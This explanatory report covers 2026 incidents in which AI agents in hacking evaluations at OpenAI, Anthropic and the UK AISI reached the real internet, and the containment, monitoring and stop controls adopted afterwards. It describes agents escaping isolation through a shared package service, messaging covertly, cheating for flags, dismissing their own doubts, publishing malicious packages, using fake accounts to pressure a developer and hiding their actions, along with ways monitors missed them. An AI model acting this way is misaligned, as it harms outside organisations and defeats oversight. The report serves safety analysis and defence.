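OpenAI's incident happened while the company was running ExploitGym, the large exploit benchmark it later used to assess Astra. Each task gives an agent a piece of software to break into and a flag to retrieve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never planned to release. Sol played a smaller part.

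OpenAI turned off its production classifiers and reduced refusals. It also ran the agents without the standing instructions and automatic reviews of actions that come with released models.

Isolation was supposed to make up for this. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Many tasks need extra software, so agents could request it from a package service that OpenAI ran on its internal network, and the service fetched it from outside. This shared service connected the agents to each other and to the internet, which the sandboxes were meant to prevent.

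### Warning signs from May to July

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May another agent needed a file it could not get, and left a note on the service asking other agents for it. The next day agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board.

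By 26 May, agents had gained internet access, partly by using information from the board. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, at about that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet use.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued until the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' access and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

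One team had seen the message board in May and responders had in June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about it or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but OpenAI then gave agents the same kind of task with access to the same service. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The decision on 27 June to let suspicious activity continue after an alert probably did the most harm, because it came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. The activity was inside OpenAI's own network, and staff may have let it continue because a hacking test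 produces activity that looks like hacking.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks, and they were in effect breaking into the company to look up the test answers. No person had told them to go there.

On 9 July an agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. It found no solutions there, but it gained a base for later attacks. On 10 July another agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials and shared them on the message board. On 11 July agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on Sol repeated part of the attack and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face cut off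 their access on 13 July, according to Dubach.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which draws on METR's reading of the records, says that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on their own review of those records at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

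The agents divided up the work, with some looking for flaws, others searching for credentials, and others coordinating. A few stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever access might help the group. But agents also got in each other's way, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

Some agents wrote about doubts in their reasoning. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it still needed a solution. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, so one agent's caution gave little protection against the rest.

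### Why the agents kept going

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. The attack therefore came almost entirely from agents assigned these unsolved tasks, some of which may have had no solution.

Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating after they reached the internet, so difficulty alone does not explain their persistence. They had also learned from the benchmark's public materials that it checks whether a model used the intended flaw, so they expected their answers to fail and kept looking for a proper solution. They continued to attack Hugging Face for days, although this could not raise their scores because OpenAI's internal version of the benchmark did not make that check.

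OpenAI identified four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It traced some of these to training. Attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced them. Severe forms of unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI believes this communication began when agents trained to work together carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

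OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor, then applied it to old records. The results show that the behaviour was detectable in those records, but not that the monitoring OpenAI had in May could have detected it.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The agents had turned to OpenAI's own network on 13 July, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers.

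An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual use of credentials that day, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlighted that OpenAI then learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that they had already been revoked. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, more than a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its systems.

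Hugging Face suffered the most serious harm. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read information. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

In its July announcement, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. It did not mention the messages in May, the alert in June or the outage, either then or in its updates of 28 and 29 July. OpenAI published that history on 26 August, describing two months of escalating behaviour, some of which staff had seen. Without it, readers in July could have taken the incident for a sudden breakout by an exceptionally capable model.

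### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, all in environments belonging to Irregular, the outside security laboratory.

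The models ran without Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. The environments were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left a connection open, and neither noticed. Each prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to find a flag on another machine. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.

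Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the web address of a real one. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In every run, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

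Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software. It spent most of the run trying to get an account there, and looked for money to pay for what it needed to register. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

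Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. That limited the damage, but Mythos 5 had not targeted these companies, and the package would have affected anyone who installed it. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published it.

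An unnamed internal research model at Anthropic also could not reach its simulated target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the system as real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest of these incidents was in April, so at least one intrusion went undetected for about three months.

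### The fourth incident

Anthropic's first review was incomplete because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Irregular had built this environment too. The discovery brought the total to seven runs.

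Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that such serious cases were rare in Anthropic's records, but it does not rule out milder ones. The search also relied on automated methods, which had already missed one incident. The figure of seven in 481 million does not measure how likely a model is to attack a real target. The scan escalated only about 2% of the transcripts, and a model has little chance to attack a real organisation unless it has a hacking task and a way to reach it.

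### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failure. The models' written reasoning often described real systems as simulated, which Anthropic took as evidence that the models had made an understandable mistake. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By 31 August Anthropic had added two alignment failures to its diagnosis: biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It still saw a failure of operational security as well, and admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

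On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July claims about what the models had believed. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It had since run experiments to test those statements, mostly on the Mythos 5 incident.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. Staff showed fresh copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

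Staff then restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. This method, called resampling, can show whether a piece of information affects a model's behaviour. At a point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of attempts in which it acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. However, it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of attempts with or without the extra evidence. If it had acted because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, the extra evidence should have lowered that 45% share.

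Clearer information did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic inserted a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

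Opus 4.7, by contrast, had accepted that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, which makes it less encouraging than it seemed in July. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model continued its attack in most attempts.

These experiments are limited because resampled runs begin with the model already partway through a questionable plan, and another model supplies some of the responses it receives. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to classify much of the output. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest, and it could not identify a single cause in the model's training. Still, the September diagnosis is better supported than the July one because it rests on changes in the model's behaviour as well as the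 reasons the model gave.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. Both diagnoses can be right, because the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' recklessness helps explain why they attacked.

### Other models in Irregular's environments

Irregular's mistake affected other developers too. On 29 July it notified OpenAI of an incident in which a model had internet access despite being told it had none. The fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. According to OpenAI, the model broke into the real website and found credentials that it used to operate the site. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts Google's statement that its Gemini model accessed three real organisations during an Irregular evaluation in May. One evaluator's error can expose many organisations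 because several developers may use the same evaluator.

In August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking other organisations, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat any initial scan with caution.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag.

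The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The sandbox protected only AISI's other systems. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could use the internet for. AISI said it had not previously been clear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

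The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI later acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs (21% of its runs), and Sol took two in a single run (3% of its runs). The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Sol used access that another company's agent had left exposed.

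In the most serious case, described in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded, without properly checking, that its simulated target used software from a public project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created false identities to pressure the developer into accepting it.

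Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old outsider, warned the developer that the code was malicious. SC Media reported that the agent tried to hide what it had done and used a separate fake account to discredit him. The developer rejected the code, but Mythos 5 continued until the run ended because it had used all its allotted tokens.

Sol's two actions were less serious. It used real accounts and services outside the simulated range while looking for a way in. It also placed attack material, intended for a simulated system, on the public internet. That attempt failed, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

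### What caused AISI's incident

Faulty instructions were partly to blame for the unsanctioned behaviour. In some runs, AISI had mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reported that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

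On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began checking the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

AISI notified GitHub and other affected parties, told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. It found no evidence of real-world harm, although the agents had tried to deceive real people. It acknowledged that the worst attempts failed partly because people were vigilant, and that several nearly succeeded.

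In August AISI did not claim to know whether the agents had understood that their actions were real. AISI (2026) returned to this question on 23 October, the day Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

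Newer models behaved better in these simulations. In Anthropic's September simulations of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the improvement, and the existing experiments can't settle it. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were more careful because they recognised a test.

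Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model said it was in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 also justified its behaviour by saying it was in a simulation when its targets were real.

### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of the activity** | Warning signs from 8 May, intrusion into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | January to July | 25–28 July |
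| **Models** | Internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| **Safeguards off** | Production classifiers, some refusals and other product safeguards | Classifiers and monitoring | Developers' cyber classifiers |
| **Intended isolation** | No direct internet access, with packages from an internal service | No internet access | Open internet access, with a sandbox to protect AISI's systems |
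| **Instructions** | Exploit a piece of software and retrieve a flag | Retrieve a flag in a simulation with no internet access, with no stated scope | Attack the named networks and leave certain others alone, with no rules for internet use |
| **Scale** | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack | Four incidents in seven runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| **Who noticed** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | Anthropic, in reviews in July and August | AISI, on 28 July |
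| **Known harm** | Intrusion into Hugging Face, use of accounts on other services, compromise of OpenAI's own research systems | Intrusions into several organisations, with data taken and some records deleted | No evidence of lasting harm, but attempts to deceive real people |
| **First public disclosure** | 21 July | 30 July, with the fourth incident on 9 September | 4 August |

In each case, at least some agents had a task they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's agents had exploit tasks that no model had solved, several of Anthropic's models could not reach their simulated target, and some of AISI's prompts ruled out the intended solution. The agents also had little reason or opportunity to give up. OpenAI listed the lack of a safe way out of difficult tasks as a cause, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task before it attacked real systems.

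Many of the agents also recorded doubts and then dismissed them. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that, in several of the incidents, agents seemed to sense that they were doing something bad but rationalised it. These doubts might have warned a person or monitor reading the agents' reasoning at the time, but in all three cases the activity continued for days or went unnoticed for months.

The amount of harm did not depend on how sophisticated the attack was. OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws, but Anthropic's models caused damage with basic techniques against poorly protected systems. A less capable model can harm outsiders if it can connect to their systems and has a reason to do so. The agents also differed in whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale, a few of AISI's reused each other's work, and each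 of Anthropic's acted alone. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but Mythos 5 tried to disguise what it was doing in AISI's test.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which got past a barrier, from the Anthropic and Google models, which had unintended live access. A stronger barrier might have stopped OpenAI's agents, and checking the connection before each test would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Neither would have helped AISI, because it had chosen to allow internet access and had to rely on the agents to use it properly.

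All three organisations had removed safeguards, so it is impossible to tell from the incidents alone how much difference each missing safeguard made. There is clearer evidence on the effect of instructions. Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly stated the scope. AISI's prompt named the systems that were off limits, but Mythos 5 still tried to attack them in most runs where the task seemed to have no other solution.

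## How tests without safeguards are contained and watched

When testers switch off a model's refusals and classifiers, they must rely on the environment around the model and on the people and software watching it. Developers tightened both after the incidents. On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and said it follows them itself. OpenAI announced most of its new rules in August, and on 18 November it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how they fit together.

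日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the November statement, reports that OpenAI thinks alignment training alone cannot yet prevent harm during research. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on isolation and monitoring until a model leaves the research stage. Models in research may not have finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run far more agents than a customer would, in one case 10,000 on a single mathematical problem.

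### Isolation

Under Anthropic's practices, a hacking test runs by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model. This rule addresses both the mistake in Irregular's environments, where a connection stayed open, and AISI's decision to give its agents open access. AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations and is now building similar controls into its cyber ranges. Its staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

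In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but got online through a shared service. OpenAI therefore now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet through any other system, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that those jobs can still use. It also puts separate network controls around the sandbox and around the whole group of computers, so that one break-in should not be enough to get out. The strictest rules apply to Astra, models specialised in hacking and all other hacking-related work.

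In August OpenAI allowed high-risk jobs to use stored copies of web pages and could let other jobs fetch live pages case by case. On 20 September an agent training on a search task found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. A month later OpenAI said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation.

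Sealing a test makes it less realistic, since human attackers download tools and look things up online. Anthropic allows exceptions, but only after working with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. AISI's July test would not have met this sensible condition.

### Checks before the test

Anthropic's partners must verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. This check would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environments. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* linked Irregular to an incident involving Meta, as well as those involving Anthropic and OpenAI.

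A correct configuration can still contain an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did. Partners should therefore have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this closely, with the sandbox disconnected from the internet and ideally enclosed in a second one. They should tell the model to stop and report if it escapes.

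Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length for ways out because partners may run an evaluation thousands of times. A short trial can make a sandbox look much safer than it is. If one run in 1,000 would find a particular way out, ten trial runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have more than a 99% chance.

The trial also depends on the model reporting what it finds. A model that found a weakness and did not report it would give its testers false confidence, which is a good reason for the supervision and the second sandbox.

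OpenAI runs similar trials on a larger scale, using its strongest models to attack its research environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI could then fix those flaws before another model used them. But the results also show that a hardened environment can still have many ways out, and a more capable model may find others.

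Partners must also confirm that a task is solvable in principle. Anthropic warned that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. After some of its prompts wrongly ruled out the intended route, AISI added checks that its tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by that route.

This check works best when the testers built the challenge, because they can confirm that the target is online and run their own solution. It is much harder to apply to a search for unknown flaws in real software, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Such tasks are among the best tests of whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, so evaluators can't drop them. Agents therefore need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is changing its training so that models earn credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping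 safely.

### A written scope

Testers should tell the model in every prompt which targets it may attack, what it may do to them and which networks it must leave alone. None of the prompts in Anthropic's first three incidents specified which systems were in scope, and AISI did not explain in its prompt what the agents could use the internet for.

Anthropic also asks partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If testers leave a connection open by mistake, the claim is false, and a model that notices the connection may conclude that everything it can see is part of a simulation. The instruction not to use the connection would still apply.

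Some evidence suggests that instructions help. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In experiments OpenAI called preliminary, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the released ChatGPT. The harness and instructions changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

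Instructions are still much weaker than a barrier. Mythos 5 tried to attack networks that AISI's prompt had explicitly forbidden. In Anthropic's later experiments, the model became less likely to stop the further it got from a reminder of the scope. Testers might do better to repeat the scope during a long run than to state it only once at the start.

### Monitoring during the test

None of the tests that went wrong had a dedicated monitor watching the agents as they worked. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident occurred.

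A monitor in a hacking test has to distinguish attacks on the practice target from attacks on anything else. It can't just block exploits, as a classifier on a public product might, because the test measures exploits. Anthropic therefore asks partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise and have it continuously check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

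For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment. When it flags an action, it blocks that action before the harness carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person.

In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are more thorough but cost more to run. The investigators check the model's available reasoning and its full sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good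 score.) From 7 August, the requirement also covered all use of Astra with tools. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, it covered all internal use of frontier models with tools.

The original cut-off at Sol's level was hard to justify as a measure of danger, because some of Anthropic's models had caused damage with basic techniques.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored, though the proportion varies widely between workloads. This is a substantial cost at OpenAI's scale, and it gives developers a reason to monitor selectively unless a rule prevents it.

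### Power to stop a run

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about the ExploitGym run and let the agents continue. OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. The most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

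OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. In August it was developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. These changes should make it harder for warning signs to get lost between teams, as they did before the July intrusion.

Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern, and its teams then have another 30 minutes to judge it, so an hour can pass before they decide. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, the malicious package was online for about an hour and reached 15 real systems. OpenAI's rule is better suited to an escalation like its own, which lasted for weeks. Anthropic's approach of blocking first and alerting a person afterwards offers more protection against a single fast action, provided that the classifier recognises it.

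The incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's new arrangements. The monitor detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown had failed and that staff had to stop the run manually. Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) also described an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

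OpenAI then introduced a central stopping system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it covers every research workload that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program, which removes the risk that a run continues because that function is missing or faulty.

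The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the run, so they don't include the time needed to notice and judge a problem. In September, a person began reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, and most of the delay came after that. A reliable stop would have removed much of that delay, but it would not have helped in June, when staff decided not to use the power they had.

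### What developers paused

The developers stopped some of their work while they put these controls in place:

| Organisation and work paused | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | From July, with many Astra jobs still paused on 18 August | Review of each job, and changes where it did not meet the new security rules |
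| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments, attacks on them by testers, and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs that give more evidence of alignment and show that the safeguards work |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Investigation of the September failure, and new blocks at two independent layers |
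| Anthropic, outside hacking tests of unreleased models | From July, resumed by 31 August | Partners' commitment to the new practices |
| Anthropic, its own hacking tests | Briefly, resumed by 31 August | The live classifier, a review of recent transcripts and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| Anthropic, higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A live classifier, with manual review or an updated classifier for the rest |

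Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest training runs but continued smaller runs and evaluations. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first so that work could resume before other research. AISI ended all related evaluations on 28 July and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Its August report gave no date for resuming.

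OpenAI had paused a model for a related reason before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests, adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more control.

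In early July, OpenAI resumed hacking tests after blocking the routes it knew about. The conditions in the table are stricter because they also require protection against routes nobody has found yet. But most of them describe work to complete, and the developer decides when it has done enough.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous. The same approach would suit a dangerous capability test, because the tester would have to write down in advance why the environment should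 contain the model and what evidence would justify restarting the test.

### Review after the test

Anthropic started a company-wide security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

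A sample can easily miss rare behaviour. In its first review, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. Suppose reviewers had chosen a share *f* of those transcripts at random and always recognised a bad run when they read one. The chance of missing any particular bad run is 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one of the six is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

| Share reviewed | Transcripts to read | Chance of catching at least one bad run | Chance of catching all six |
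|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | About one in a trillion |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | About one in a million |
| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 141,006 | 100% | 100% |

A developer that read a sample of 1,410 transcripts would have had a 94% chance of missing all six bad runs, so finding nothing wrong would be little reassurance. Catching one bad run could prompt a full investigation, but the developer has to find all six to notify every affected organisation, and a sample is almost useless for that.

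Bad runs were much more common in AISI's case, at 10 out of 122, or about 8%. A reviewer who read 12 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 66% chance of finding at least one bad run, compared with 0.05% for 12 transcripts from Anthropic's set. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common misbehaviour, but not to rule out rare and serious incidents.

Reviewers can improve their chances of finding an attack by starting with suspicious runs, such as those with unexpected network activity, instead of choosing at random. An agent needs a connection to attack an outside organisation. AISI discovered its incident through an alert about unusual outgoing data. This method depends on good records, and reviewers could still miss an attack that resembles ordinary traffic.

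Software can also read every transcript, but then false alarms become the main difficulty. A monitor that caught all six bad runs and wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 1,000 would produce about 141 false alarms, so about 96% of its alerts would be wrong. If staff paused every run they couldn't clear in 30 minutes, they might stop many harmless tests. If they got used to dismissing alerts, they might dismiss a real one.

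Human reviewers have made that mistake in a related process at Anthropic. Automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but the reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

Monitors also miss things. Forkast reported that a later review of the September incident found that OpenAI's monitoring had not flagged earlier attempts to use the same route. Chain-of-thought monitoring can also fail because a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. Training can make this worse if it rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent. Anthropic found that it had accidentally scored the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and it added technical measures to make this less likely. It also modified the live classifier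 for its training environments so that models would not learn to evade it.

For these reasons, OpenAI measures how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. A model that cheats is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to do so.

Under the November statement, OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. If staff disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

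### How strong the evidence is

Most of the evidence that these controls work comes from the organisations that run them. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. However, developers find it easier to detect an attack they have already studied. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already received an alert two weeks before the intrusion.

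Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This suggests the barriers mostly held, though the search relied on automated monitors, which could have missed a case. The errors also show that configuration mistakes were not confined to Irregular.

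The September incident is more informative about OpenAI's controls because it happened after the company had strengthened them. Monitoring detected the problem quickly, but the isolation and the automatic stop failed. The incident did little direct harm because the agent had only a limited connection and used it to ask a chatbot for help. The same failures during a hacking test could have done much more damage, which supports OpenAI's decision to pause its most capable models for 11 days.

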